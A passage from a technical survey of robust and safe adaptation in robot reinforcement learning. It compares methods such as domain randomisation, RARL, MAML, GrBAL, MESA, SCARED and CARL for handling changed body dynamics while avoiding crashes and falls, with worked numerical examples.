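In simulation, ADAPT worked well against disturbances absent from the policy's training. On a car subject to hills, steering errors or random noise, transferring the policy directly led to a total penalty 1.5 to 5 times as high as with ADAPT. On a two-link arm with altered link masses, the penalties were similar. ADAPT kept the arm closer to its path but used more torque, which the reward also penalised. Harrison and colleagues then tried adding ADAPT to a policy trained over varied parameters. For parameter errors included in that training, the policy did slightly better on its own, though less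 consistently. For hills and control errors, adding ADAPT helped substantially, and they recommend combining it with this kind of training.

### The cost of one policy for every body

A common objection to all such training is that a policy trained to work on every body won't work especially well on any of them. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a policy trained across widely different dynamics may behave conservatively even on the standard robot, and that nothing guarantees its behaviour under arbitrary conditions. The results for Hopper suggest that the loss in performance can be small. It is probably larger when different bodies need different actions, as narrow and wide cars do at a tight corner.

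Widening the training range does not reliably solve the second problem either. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compares four widths of randomisation. The two widest overlapped with the shifted test conditions but did not consistently beat the narrower ones. A wider range covers more physical variation but makes the task harder to learn.

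Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts*, provide a test in which the body changes during use. A simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, walks for 5,000 steps, and after the first 500 either its mass rises by 15 per cent or its actuators weaken to 76 per cent of their strength. The recovery score compares the reward after the change with the reward before it, so a score of 1 means no loss:

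| Fixed policy | Heavier: recovery | Heavier: total reward | Weaker: recovery | Weaker: total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.001 | 18,411 | 0.437 | 9,562 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.902 | 14,204 | 0.571 | 9,578 |
| RARL | 0.511 | 6,086 | 1.056 | 10,425 |

With weakened actuators, RARL has by far the best recovery score but only a slightly higher total, probably because it earned little before the change. If the recovery score is the average reward after the change divided by the same policy's earlier reward $r_0$, the total is about $r_0 \times (500 + 4{,}500 \times \text{score})$. This gives $r_0 \approx 2.0$ per step for RARL, 3.1 for domain randomisation and 3.9 for ordinary training. The heavier robot gives similar figures of 2.2, 3.1 and 3.7. So on the unchanged robot, RARL seems to have earned little more than half as much as the ordinary policy, and domain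 randomisation about four-fifths as much.

These losses fit the objection, but poor training could also explain them, especially since Pinto and colleagues found no comparable loss on their own tasks. Jayasinghe and colleagues ran these policies as comparisons for a competing method. Their results also differ between robots. With 15 per cent more mass, the randomised policy scored higher than the ordinary one on the two-legged Cassie (17,268 against 16,755) and varied far less between trials, but it scored lower on the humanoid H1 (23,509 against 24,548).

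Newer methods try to reduce the drawbacks by choosing training conditions more carefully. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, argue that domain randomisation trains as much on easy bodies as on hard ones, and that a search for the worst case among a few sampled bodies can miss a worse one between them. Their method gives more weight to bodies on which the policy currently does badly but limits how far the weights can move from the original mixture, whereas EPOpt discards every episode that scores above a cutoff. In their own comparison, Kim and Sreenath report better results than earlier robust methods on unfamiliar dynamics, with no loss of performance on familiar ones.

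The broadest comparison, *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), brings together 17 robust methods, including RARL and domain randomisation, and evaluates methods under 273 kinds and degrees of disturbance. The robust methods did better than standard ones on average, but both groups got markedly worse as the changes grew. The type of change a method was designed for did not reliably predict which changes it handled well. A designer who expects a heavier limb therefore can't trust a method just because it was meant for changed dynamics, and has to test it with heavier limbs.

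There is less evidence about changes of shape. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that its method beats domain randomisation and worst-case training in most of its environments, but the changes it describes are to mass, friction and gravity. Jayasinghe and colleagues change mass, friction and actuator strength, but not shape.

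## Can a controller learn beforehand how to adapt quickly and safely?

A fixed policy has to cope with a new body from the first step, and robust policies get markedly worse as the body differs more from those in training. In meta-learning, the designer again trains the controller on many source environments, but judges it by how well it performs after a little practice in each one. The controller may be mediocre on a new body at first, as long as it improves quickly. However, it practices on the new body itself, so fast improvement is only safe if little goes wrong during practice.

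### Fast adaptation and the first episode

The best-known method is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, designed for any model that learns by gradient descent. Gradient descent changes a model's weights $\theta$ in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss, a measure of how badly the model performs. MAML searches for starting weights from which one such step works well in every source environment $i$:

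$$\min_\theta \sum_i L_i(\theta_i'), \qquad \theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta),$$

where $L_i$ is the loss in environment $i$ and $\alpha$ is the step size. The inner step adapts a copy of the weights to one environment. The outer training then changes $\theta$ so that the adapted copies perform better.

Suppose a controller has a single weight $\theta$, and $c$ is the value that suits the current body. The loss is $(\theta-c)^2$ and its gradient is $2(\theta-c)$, so one gradient step of size 0.25 moves $\theta$ halfway to $c$. The two source environments have $c=1$ and $c=-1$. Starting from $\theta=0$, one step reduces the loss in either environment from 1 to 0.25. On a new body with $c=3$, far outside the source range, one step from the same start reduces the loss from 9 to 2.25.

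That is a large improvement after one step, but the controller had to run with $\theta=0$, at a loss of 9, to collect the data for that step. If it keeps collecting data and taking steps, its losses are 9, 2.25, 0.56 and so on. These add up to 12, and three quarters of that comes from the first round, before any adaptation. If a loss of 9 means driving off the road, fast adaptation helps only from the second attempt on.

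The first round can also be long. Finn and colleagues tested MAML on the simulated cheetah and ant, which had to run at a new speed or in a new direction with unchanged bodies. Each gradient step used 20 episodes, or 40 when the ant had to learn whether to run forwards or backwards. MAML performed well after two or three steps, much faster than ordinary pretraining followed by the same kind of updates, but on the cheetah this still took 40 to 60 episodes. In the 2020 tests of safety-critical adaptation, Zhang and colleagues allowed only ten adaptation episodes on most tasks, too few for this version of MAML to make its first update.

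MAML's objective can even make the first episode worse, because it includes only the losses after adaptation. Suppose the loss in the second source environment is $2(\theta+1)^2$ instead. One step of size 0.25 now takes $\theta$ to exactly $-1$ there, wherever it starts. MAML therefore sets the starting weight to 1, which is already optimal in the first environment, and the loss after one step is zero in both. Before that step, the loss in the second environment is 8, compared with 0.89 at $\theta=-1/3$, the starting weight that minimizes the average loss without adaptation.

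### Learning from the last few moments of motion

A controller needs much less practice if it learns how the new body moves instead of directly learning a new policy. Every step of motion gives it a correct example of where the body goes next, while the total reward of an episode is one number that doesn't show which actions were responsible.

Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, applied meta-learning to a dynamics model, a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. They trained its starting weights so that one gradient step on the last $M$ moments of motion would improve its predictions for the next $K$. On the cheetah, both numbers were 32, which covers less than a second. At every time step, their method, GrBAL, does the following:

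1. Start from the meta-trained weights.
2. Take one gradient step that reduces the prediction error over the last $M$ steps.
3. Use the adjusted model to compare many possible sequences of actions.
4. Carry out the first action of the chosen plan, discard the adjustment and begin again.

Since each adjustment lasts for only one step, the model never drifts from its starting weights, and the controller needs no signal when the body changes. The method assumes that the body stays the same across each short stretch of data, which is false just after a joint fails. Eight steps after the failure, 24 of the 32 steps in the window still come from the healthy body, so the model partly adapts to that body instead of the damaged one.

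Nagabandi and colleagues cut the motor torque to a randomly chosen joint of the simulated cheetah in each training run. They then disabled a joint that had always worked in training, and in a separate test they switched which joint was disabled midway through a run. They did the same with the legs of the simulated ant. GrBAL earned more reward than the other methods they tested with the same amount of data. When an ant's leg failed midway through a run, GrBAL also outperformed a model that was trained on unlimited data from the test environment but could not adjust to the failure.

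The most informative comparison is with an ordinary dynamics model that also took a gradient step on the last $M$ moments but had no meta-training. These updates helped with unfamiliar joints and legs, but when the failure came in the middle of a run, the updated model did worse than the same model without updates. Quick adaptation therefore requires both recent data and starting weights suited to this kind of update.

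Training took the equivalent of 1.5 to 3 hours of experience, against about two days for methods that learn a policy without a dynamics model. By these durations, it used 16 to 32 times less data, not the 1,000 times less that Nagabandi and colleagues report. They also tested how the range of training conditions affects performance, using a simulated arm under different forces. The model trained on the widest range did best, and the one trained without disturbances did worst. Models trained on intermediate ranges performed about equally well under a force beyond those in their training.

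None of these tests included a count of catastrophes. The cheetah's reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for effort, so a plan that scrapes the head along the floor loses no reward if the robot keeps its speed. The model also gives no estimate of its epistemic uncertainty, and the planner uses its predictions without allowing for error. A run of 32 steps is much less risky than 20 episodes, but a fast car can still leave the road in less than a second.

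### Learning which actions are dangerous

MESA, which Luo and colleagues tested on the disabled cheetah and ant, applies meta-learning to danger itself. It trains a *safety critic*, a network that estimates how likely an action is to lead to a later violation if the robot then continues with its current policy $\pi$:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}^{\pi}(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0} \gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,k}\, c_{t+k}\Big].$$

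Here $c$ is 1 in a state that violates the constraint and 0 otherwise. A violation ends the episode, so at most one term in the sum is nonzero. The discount $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is usually 0.8, so if a fall is certain $k$ steps from now, the correct value is $0.8^k$.

The critic learns from single steps in logged data. For each one, training reduces the loss

$$\Big(Q(s_t,a_t) - \big[c_t + \gamma_{\text{risk}}(1-c_t)\,\mathbb{E}_{a_{t+1}\sim\pi}\,\bar{Q}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big]\Big)^2,$$

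where $\bar{Q}$ is a separate copy of the critic that provides the target for learning. In a violating state the target is 1. In any other state it is 0.8 times the estimate for the next step. With enough data, the step before a fall gets a value near 0.8, the step before that 0.64, and so on. This is how the critic learns to recognise a dangerous lean well before the head reaches the floor.

Training has three phases. Luo and colleagues first apply MAML to the critic, using logged data from several source bodies, so that one gradient step on data from any of these bodies improves its estimates for that body. They then adjust the critic with a smaller dataset from the target body, usually in 500 updates. The same dataset trains a *recovery policy*, which chooses actions with the lowest estimated risk. In the last phase, the robot learns its task on the target body. A task policy proposes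 each action $a$, and the robot carries it out if $Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) \le \epsilon$. Otherwise the recovery policy takes over. The critic and both policies keep learning during this phase. The critic must do so because the risk of an action depends on what the task policy will do next.

The threshold $\epsilon$ and the discount together determine how early the recovery policy can take over. For the cheetah, $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and the discount is 0.8. Since $0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$ and $0.8^{11} \approx 0.086$, even a perfect critic triggers recovery at most ten steps before a fall that is certain to happen, or seven steps if the fall has a probability of one half. For the ant, $\epsilon$ is 0.3, which allows at most five steps before a fall that is certain. These settings are adequate only if the recovery policy can rescue the robot in that time, and a robot with a weak joint may need longer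 than a healthy one.

Luo and colleagues compared MESA with two methods that use the same switch between policies. Recovery RL trains its critic on the target dataset alone. The multi-task method trains one critic on pooled data from all the source bodies, then adjusts it to the target body. If MESA did better than Recovery RL, that would show that data from other bodies help. Doing better than the multi-task method would show that the way the critic learns from those data also matters.

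MESA cut violations by up to half while learning the task about as well as the best alternative. The advantage was clearest on the cheetah and the ant. On CartPole, it performed similarly to the other methods, and in the navigation tasks the multi-task method came close. Luo and colleagues suggest that the safe routes in those tasks barely change with the dynamics, so one pooled critic is enough. The dead joints in the cheetah and ant have a much larger effect on which movements are safe. MESA also had fewer violations and higher reward than the multi-task method when the cheetah's joints lost only part of their power.

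MESA assumes that all environments have the same violating states and differ only in their dynamics. This suits a dead joint, because the cheetah's head must stay off the floor whichever joint fails. But a wider car touches the road edge from positions that are safe for a narrow one, and a critic trained on narrow cars would still rate those positions as safe. The target data might correct this error, but only if they include a wide car touching the edge.

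### The accidents in the target dataset

The target data are the main weakness of the method. These are the datasets behind MESA's results:

| Task | Source datasets | Steps in each | Violating steps in each | Target steps | Violating target steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 20–25 | 10,000 | 680 | about 100 | 15 |
| Navigation 2 | 20–25 | 10,000 | 1,200 | about 200 | 36 |
| CartPole | 20 | about 20,000 | 4,500 | 1,000 | 200 |
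| Half-Cheetah | 4 | about 400,000 | 14,000 | 40,000 | 2,400 |
| Ant | 3 | about 400,000 | 113,000 | 40,000 | 11,200 |

The violations in the source data are harmless if they come from a simulator, but those in the target data happened on the new body. Luo and colleagues point out that a robot needs examples of unsafe behaviour to learn to be safe, but producing more of them means protecting itself less.

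The 40,000 target steps for the cheetah amount to 40 full episodes. If each contained one fall, the robot would have fallen 40 times before the published count began. Recovery RL and the multi-task method also use this dataset, so the comparison between the three is fair. But a method that needs no recorded data from the target body would avoid these 40 falls. If such a method fell $N$ times while learning the task and MESA fell half as often, MESA's total would be $40 + N/2$, which is lower than $N$ only if $N$ is greater than 80.

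Luo and colleagues tested how small the dataset can be. On the cheetah, MESA performed nearly as well with 10,000 target steps, or ten episodes, as with 40,000. With 5,000 or 2,500, the critic had too little data to learn the constraint well, and performance dropped more clearly. At one fall per recorded episode, reducing the dataset from 40,000 steps to 10,000 lowers the break-even point from 80 falls to 20. The smaller dataset is much more realistic for a physical robot, but recording it would still involve ten falls, as many as the ten adaptation episodes in the 2020 cheetah test could produce in total.

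The MESA experiments varied the size of the dataset but not the share of violations in it, so they do not show whether the critic needs examples of falls on the new body. Safe steps also show where an action takes this body. If the source data have already taught the critic that a low head is dangerous, safe steps might be enough to show which actions now lower the head. Repeating the experiment without the 2,400 violating steps in the cheetah's target data would test this. If MESA still did well, a robot could collect the data by moving slowly and carefully, and the objection would be much weaker.

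Luo and colleagues expect the critic to overestimate danger at first, and to do so less as it learns from the task policy, because, they say, the source data consist largely of violations. For the cheetah, though, violations make up only 3.5 per cent of the source steps. The critic may still overestimate danger at first because the policies that produced the data were random or only partly trained, and such policies are more likely to fall from a given position than a skilled one. Whether this makes the critic cautious enough on an unfamiliar body depends on how much worse the new body is.

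### Limits on cost before and after adaptation

A more direct approach adds a cost limit to meta-learning itself. In the simplest version, training looks for starting weights whose adapted copies all satisfy the limit:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i L_i(\theta_i') \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_i(\theta_i') \le d \ \text{ for every } i,$$

where $C_i$ is the expected cost in environment $i$. This does not solve the problem of the first episode. In the one-weight example, suppose that the cost equals the loss and the limit is 4. On the body with $c=3$, the adapted controller satisfies the limit with a cost of 2.25, even though it broke the limit with a cost of 9 while collecting its data. The limit therefore has to cover every policy along the way, as in Ni and Kamgarpour's definition of safe exploration.

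*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods of this kind, which differ in what they guarantee. Khattar and colleagues (2023) prove bounds on reward and constraint violations averaged over many tasks. Such bounds still allow a large violation on a single task, since an average overrun of 1 across ten bodies could mean an overrun of 10 on one and none on the rest. Guan and colleagues (2024) train a network on recorded data to recognise a task from its safety constraints. SafeMeta, by Xu and Zhu (2025), calculates each safe policy update from a formula and guarantees "anytime safety", which also covers the policies used during adaptation. Safety-critical adaptation needs this kind of guarantee. Ni and Kamgarpour's algorithm has a similar one for new tasks from the training distribution.

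Moeini and colleagues tested SafeMeta as a comparison for their own method. It earned higher rewards on a cheetah and an ant that had to run at new speeds, but its violations did not decrease as it adapted. A version of MAML that subtracted a penalty for cost from the reward failed to become both safe and successful in any of their environments. These results don't disprove SafeMeta's guarantee, since the tests used neural networks on tasks that may not satisfy its assumptions, but they are a reason to measure violations even when a method comes with a proof.

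### Adapting without changing the weights

In the last few years, researchers have also trained policies that adapt while their weights stay fixed, which is called *in-context* adaptation. Such a policy receives the history of its own states, actions, rewards and costs as an additional input. Once this history includes a high-cost mistake, the policy can choose a different action the next time. Because this requires no gradient steps on the robot, it avoids the risk that a bad update ruins a skill the policy already had.

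Moeini and colleagues present their method, SCARED, as the first to add safety limits to this approach. For a new environment in which the policy runs $K$ episodes, the aim is

$$\max_\theta \ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} G_k\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C_k] \le \delta \ \text{ for every episode } k,$$

where $G_k$ and $C_k$ are the total reward and cost of episode $k$, and $\delta$ is a budget that the user sets. Since the limit applies to every episode separately, a safe tenth episode can't make up for a dangerous first one. The policy also receives the remaining budget as an input. With a budget of 5, a collision that costs 1 reduces this number to 4, and the policy can become more careful for the rest of the episode.

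During pretraining, SCARED subtracts a penalty from the reward for each episode that goes over budget, but gives no credit for episodes that stay under it. If the budget is 5 and three episodes have costs of 9, 5 and 3, the overruns are 4, 0 and 0. Adding the plain differences would instead give $4+0-2=2$, so the third episode would cancel half of the first one's overrun. The penalty's weight $\lambda$ changes in proportion to the largest of these differences, which is 4 here, so $\lambda$ rises. It falls only when every episode is under budget.

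Moeini and colleagues prove that if this process reaches a point where neither the policy nor $\lambda$ changes any more, the policy satisfies every limit and earns the highest reward possible within them. The proof assumes, among other things, that a policy satisfying all the limits exists and that training finds the best policy for each value of $\lambda$. They do not prove that the process reaches such a point. The guarantee that the policy satisfies the limits also applies only to environments that training covers, so there is no guarantee for any episode in a target environment outside that range.

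Moeini and colleagues tested this in simulation. In one task, a robot crosses a grid of 81 cells with 25 obstacles and receives only its own position, not the locations of the goal or the obstacles. Two similar tasks use continuous motion. The obstacles and goals were mostly near the centre during pretraining and mostly near the edges in the tests. They prove that the training and test layouts have no overlap in the limit $\alpha \to \infty$, where $\alpha$ is a parameter, but the tests used $\alpha=0.5$, where the layouts still overlap. In two further tasks, simulated cheetah and ant robots had to run at speeds that were not used in training but were within the training range.

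As the history grew, SCARED's reward rose and its cost fell in every environment. Nearly all episodes stayed within the cost budget, and the highest cost in any episode was close to it. When the user raised the budget, SCARED took more risks and collected more reward, while the competing methods did not respond consistently. One of these, a network trained to imitate the learning history of a safe reinforcement learning algorithm, did fairly well on the grid, but on the ant its costs rose and its rewards fell over successive episodes.

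The budgets were generous for safety-critical adaptation. On the grid, they ranged from 1 to 10 obstacle hits in an episode of at most 30 steps, and the robot could continue after each hit. If a single hit ended the episode, as a catastrophe does, the budget would have to be an acceptable probability of a crash, such as 0.05. The remaining budget would then stay at 0.05 until the crash, so the policy couldn't use it to detect that a crash was near. The robot also has to make mistakes in the grid task, because it can locate an obstacle only by hitting it.

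A changed body may be easier in this respect, since an added mass affects every movement, including the safe ones. None of SCARED's tests changed the body, so they don't show whether a policy can use such evidence before its first accident. Kwon and colleagues, whose tests did change mass, friction and gravity, explicitly infer the change from recent motion. Their controller summarises that motion in a few coefficients $b_1,\dots,b_k$ and predicts the next state as $\sum_i b_i\, g_i(s,a)$, where the functions $g_i$ come from pretraining. To adapt to new data, it only has to solve a small least-squares problem for the coefficients, which both the policy and the predictions of danger then use without changing the network's weights.

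## How does planning with a learned model allow cautious adaptation?

A controller that can predict the results of its actions can reject a dangerous plan without trying it. CARL builds on PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), which Chua and colleagues designed to learn a task on a single body from little data. PETS selects actions only for high average reward.

### Searching through predicted futures

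PETS trains an ensemble of five neural networks. Each one takes the current state and action and outputs a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution for the next state, with a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. Each network trains on its own resampled copy of the recorded steps. For a state with a single number, training minimises

$$\frac{(\mu(s,a)-s')^2}{\sigma^2(s,a)} + \log \sigma^2(s,a),$$

where $s'$ is the next state that actually followed. A small variance makes any error in the mean expensive, while the second term discourages a large variance everywhere.

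To choose an action, PETS does the following:

1. Sample several hundred candidate sequences of future actions.
2. For each sequence, make 20 copies of the current state, called particles. Move each particle forward by drawing its next state from one network's prediction, and repeat until the end of the planning horizon.
3. Score the sequence by the average total reward of its particles, $R(A) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i r^i$.
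4. Keep the best sequences, sample new candidates close to them and score those, for several rounds.
5. Carry out only the first action of the winning sequence, observe the real state and start again.

This is model predictive control, which ADAPT also uses, but CARL uses a learned model and a random search. In the driving task, CARL samples 400 sequences of 25 actions and keeps the best 40. With 20 particles per sequence, one round of the search takes 200,000 predictions. This is a burden on a physical robot. Chua and colleagues consider fewer than 20 decisions per second undesirable, which leaves at most 50 milliseconds for each decision.

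The method uses data efficiently. On the simulated cheetah, it needed an eighth as many steps as soft actor-critic, a leading method that learns a policy without a model. Ensembles of probabilistic networks did better than single networks or networks that didn't predict a variance on every task except balancing a pole. How the particles moved through the ensemble made little difference when planning by average reward. This may not hold for CARL (Reward), which scores a plan by its worst particles and so depends much more on how far they spread.

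Training does not control the variances far from the data, which is a problem when the body is unfamiliar. Chua and colleagues saw them collapse to zero or grow without limit there, so they restricted each variance to the range found in training. A single network therefore cannot predict more noise than the highest level found in pretraining, however strange the new body is, and only disagreement between the networks can raise the total uncertainty further.

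### One model for many bodies

CARL trains one such ensemble on all the source bodies. At the start of each episode the simulator draws a new value of the hidden parameter $z$, and every step goes into a common dataset without a label for the body that produced it. The planner uses the ordinary average score in this phase. Crashes therefore happen fairly often, at least early on, and the model learns from these harmless crashes where the catastrophic states are.

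Since the networks never receive $z$, one that fits the pooled data has to spread its prediction over the outcomes for different bodies, such as the rising 1 kg limb and the falling 2 kg limb of the earlier example. It approximates

$$p(s' \mid s,a) = \int p(s' \mid s,a,z)\,p(z)\,dz,$$

where $p(z)$ is the distribution of bodies in pretraining. When the controller then starts on an unknown limb, its particles spread out because the model cannot tell which limb it has.

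Zhang and colleagues checked whether the spread in predicted paths reflects differences between cars in the driving task. They fixed a sequence of actions and compared the predicted paths with those taken by cars of various widths. As pretraining went on, the predicted paths came to match the range of real ones. The comparison was visual, but it supports this interpretation of the spread.

Over a long plan, however, the particles can understate these differences. For example, a hidden property might make a car drift sideways by either 0 or 0.02 at every step, so that after 25 steps it has drifted by 0 or by 0.5. If each particle instead draws a new drift at every step, with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01, its total drift is usually close to 0.25, with a standard deviation of only 0.05. Neither of the real outcomes is likely to appear among 20 particles. PETS has a variant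 in which each particle uses one network for the whole plan, but every network has trained on all the bodies, so this does not tie the particle to one body. The problem is smaller when the state reveals which body the car has. If the state includes sideways speed, for instance, a particle that has begun to drift will tend to keep drifting.

### Scoring a plan by its worst outcomes

In the target environment, CARL (Reward) changes only the score. It replaces the average with

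$$R_\gamma(A) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\ r^i \le v_{100-\gamma}(r)} r^i,$$

where $v_k(r)$ is the $k$-th percentile of the particles' rewards and $\gamma$, which here has nothing to do with discounting, is a caution level from 0 to 100. At 0 the score is the ordinary average. Zhang and colleagues used 50, which counts the worst half of the particles.

Take two plans for a corner, with ten particles each:

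| | Fast turn | Slow turn |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted rewards | −100, −90, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110, 115 | 41, 43, 45, 47, 49, 51, 53, 55, 57, 59 |
| Average of all ten | 59 | 50 |
| Sum of the worst five | 65 | 225 |
| Score at caution 50 | 6.5 | 22.5 |

PETS would take the fast turn because the eight good particles outweigh the two disastrous ones in its average. CARL (Reward) would take the slow turn.

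The formula adds up five rewards and divides by ten. Dividing by five would give the true averages of the worst halves, 13 and 45, without changing the ranking of the plans. This average of the worst outcomes is called the conditional value at risk, a measure from finance that EPOpt applies to bodies during training. CARL applies it to predictions when choosing actions, so an engineer can change the level of caution without retraining.

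Zhang and colleagues released their code as *Cautious Adaptation for RL in Safety-Critical Settings*. The caution setting in the code runs in the opposite direction from the one in the formula. A value of 100 means that all particles count, and the cautious runs use 50. MB + Finetune is the same program with the setting at 100 and no prediction of catastrophes, so comparing it with the cautious runs shows the effect of caution.

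CARL (Reward) needs no information about which states are catastrophic, but it avoids them only if they lower the reward. Suppose a third plan cuts across the kerb and earns 90 in all ten predictions. Its score at caution 50 is 45, twice that of the slow turn, so CARL (Reward) drives over the kerb.

### Predicting catastrophes directly

CARL (State) handles such cases by giving each network one more output, an estimate $c$ of the probability that the next state is catastrophic. The networks learn it from labels that the simulator attaches to every state in pretraining. The planner goes back to the ordinary average reward and subtracts a penalty:

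$$R_\lambda(A) = R(A) - \lambda\, g(A), \qquad g(A) = \sum_{i=1}^{H} \frac{\text{number of networks with } c > \beta \text{ at step } i}{|E|},$$

where $H$ is the planning horizon and $|E|$ the number of networks. In effect each network votes on whether a step ends in catastrophe, and $\beta$, set to 0.5, is the estimate it must exceed to vote yes. If the five estimates are 0.1, 0.3, 0.55, 0.6 and 0.9, three networks vote yes and the step adds 0.6 to $g$.

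The weight $\lambda$ is 10,000 times the number of networks, or 50,000 for an ensemble of five. One vote at one step carries a penalty of $50{,}000/5 = 10{,}000$, while the bonus for reaching the goal in the driving task is 100. If the fast turn above receives a single vote, its score drops from 59 to −9,941, and it ranks below any plan without votes, even one with a reward of −500. Even if only one particle in 20 triggers the vote, the average penalty is 500, still five times the bonus. In effect, the planner finds the plans with the least predicted catastrophe and uses reward to choose among them.

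This order of priorities also affects what happens when every plan looks bad. Catastrophes do not end most pretraining episodes, so the model can predict a pole that falls and then stays down. If all the networks agree, a 25-step plan in which the pole is down for the last 5 steps has a penalty of 250,000, compared with 1,000,000 if it is down for the last 20. The planner therefore picks the plan with the later fall, which gives it more time to find one that avoids the fall, though it may only postpone the failure.

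The vote misses moderate risks on which the networks agree. Suppose a car drives parallel to the road edge with its centre 0.04 away. The pretraining widths are uniform between 0.05 and 0.10, so 40 per cent of those cars are wider than 0.08 and touch the edge. Networks that fit these data well would all estimate a risk of about 0.4, and none would count towards the vote. The main text of the 2020 paper describes $g$ as an average of probabilities, which would count this risk, but the appendix gives the voting rule. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a more cautious rule for its own predictions, taking the highest cost estimate from four networks, which would also count the risk of 0.4.

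Neither rule accounts for a car wider than any in pretraining, because the networks still estimate the danger of a position as they would for a narrower car. Yet CARL (State) was the only method to get a car of width 0.20 round the corner in the 2020 tests. Its extra margin probably came from uncertainty in the predicted paths. To avoid votes, a plan has to keep nearly all of its particles away from the edge, which pushes the average path further into the road. The networks' estimates also rise gradually from 0 to 1 towards the edge, which may have helped. Either way, the margin came from the planner's uncertainty about motion and was not necessarily related to the car's width.

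### Retraining on old and new data

While it acts cautiously, CARL adds each new step to the pretraining dataset and continues to train the ensemble on the combined data. This retraining needs no reward signal. Zhang and colleagues expect the spread of predictions to narrow as the model improves, so that CARL can drive faster under the same cautious scoring. They kept the old data because it made adaptation more stable. A few cautious episodes cover only a small part of what the robot or vehicle might do, and a network trained on those alone could lose what it had learned about the rest.

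The old data also slow adaptation. On CartPole, pretraining consists of 50 planned episodes and one random one, so the first adaptation episode makes up only about 2 per cent of the data. After ten adaptation episodes, the new share is 16 per cent on CartPole and 9 per cent in the driving task. New episodes make up an even smaller share of the steps if failures cut them short. Because the networks have no input for $z$, they cannot distinguish the new pole's data from data on earlier poles. Where the old and new data cover the same states, the prediction remains a blend of the old and new bodies' dynamics. It can become specific to the new body only in states that the earlier ones seldom reached. GrBAL and the method of Kwon and colleagues avoid this by fitting recent motion separately.

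It is also unclear how much the catastrophe estimates are updated with data from the new body. The published algorithm includes retraining only for the dynamics model, although in the experiments the same networks predict both dynamics and catastrophes. This is crucial for a wide car because its first touch of the edge is the best evidence of its width, and estimates that stay fixed cannot use that evidence. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explicitly retrains both the dynamics and the safety condition at intervals, with labels from a safety sensor. It plans with an ensemble much as PETS does, but makes safety a constraint on the plan instead of a penalty.

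### A different planner for the hand

PETS could not learn to rotate the Baoding balls even in pretraining, so Zhang and colleagues built CARL on PDDM (planning with deep dynamics models) for that task. Nagabandi, Konoglie and colleagues introduced PDDM in *Deep Dynamics Models for Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2019). They also failed to get PETS to work on this task, but PDDM learned it in simulation from 100,000 steps, or 2.7 hours of motion.

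Most of the gain came from a better search. The hand drops the balls if its joints jerk independently, so PDDM generates smooth candidates: in this task each random change to an action is 70 per cent new noise and 30 per cent the previous change. It then blends all 700 candidates instead of keeping only the best few,

$$a_t = \frac{\sum_k e^{\kappa R_k}\, a_t^{(k)}}{\sum_k e^{\kappa R_k}},$$

where $R_k$ is the predicted reward of candidate $k$ and $\kappa$ sets how strongly good candidates dominate. With $\kappa = 1$ and two candidates whose rewards are 1 and 0, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. A low $\kappa$ left the hand almost still, and a high one made it so aggressive that it often dropped the balls.

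PDDM's model is simpler than that of PETS. It has three networks, each trained on squared error to predict a single next state. Their disagreement is useful early in training, when a single network tends to be overconfident. But training on squared error removes the uncertainty that CARL (Reward) relies on. If half the balls in the data roll 0 and half roll 1 after the same finger movement, the prediction with the lowest squared error is 0.5, and with enough data all three networks will predict it. The predictions then have no spread, even though the size of the ball is unknown. This may partly explain why CARL (Reward) was no better than an uncautious planner on this task. CARL (State) is affected less because its catastrophe output is still a probability, so it can reflect data in which the same movement sometimes led to catastrophe and sometimes didn't.

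### Penalising uncertainty itself

CARL (State) penalises a plan when its model predicts a bad outcome. It does not penalise a plan whose outcome the model cannot predict, as long as few networks in the ensemble predict a bad one. Many later methods therefore penalise uncertainty itself. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) describes the common form, which replaces the reward $r$ with $r - \lambda u(s,a)$, where $u$ measures the model's uncertainty. According to *World Models* (2026), $u$ is typically the largest standard deviation in the ensemble.

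*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores each planned step, by default, as its reward minus five times its predicted cost minus the variance of the ensemble's predictions. A step with a reward of 10, a cost of 1 and a variance of 2 scores 3. Unlike CARL's very large weight, these weights allow a high enough reward to outweigh a predicted cost. For example, a step with a reward of 20, a cost of 1 and no variance scores 15, while a step with a reward of 10 and no cost or variance scores 10.

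Measuring uncertainty about the body takes more care when the data carry no labels, since that uncertainty can end up in each network's own variance rather than in the disagreement between networks. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, avoid the difficulty by using the randomised simulators themselves as the ensemble. Each simulator has one fixed body. From the same state and action, every simulator computes the next state, and SPiDR adds the variance of the results to the cost:

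$$\tilde{c}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda \sum_j \mathrm{Var}(s'_j),$$

where $j$ runs over the components of the state. It then trains a policy to keep the expected total of this raised cost within the limit.

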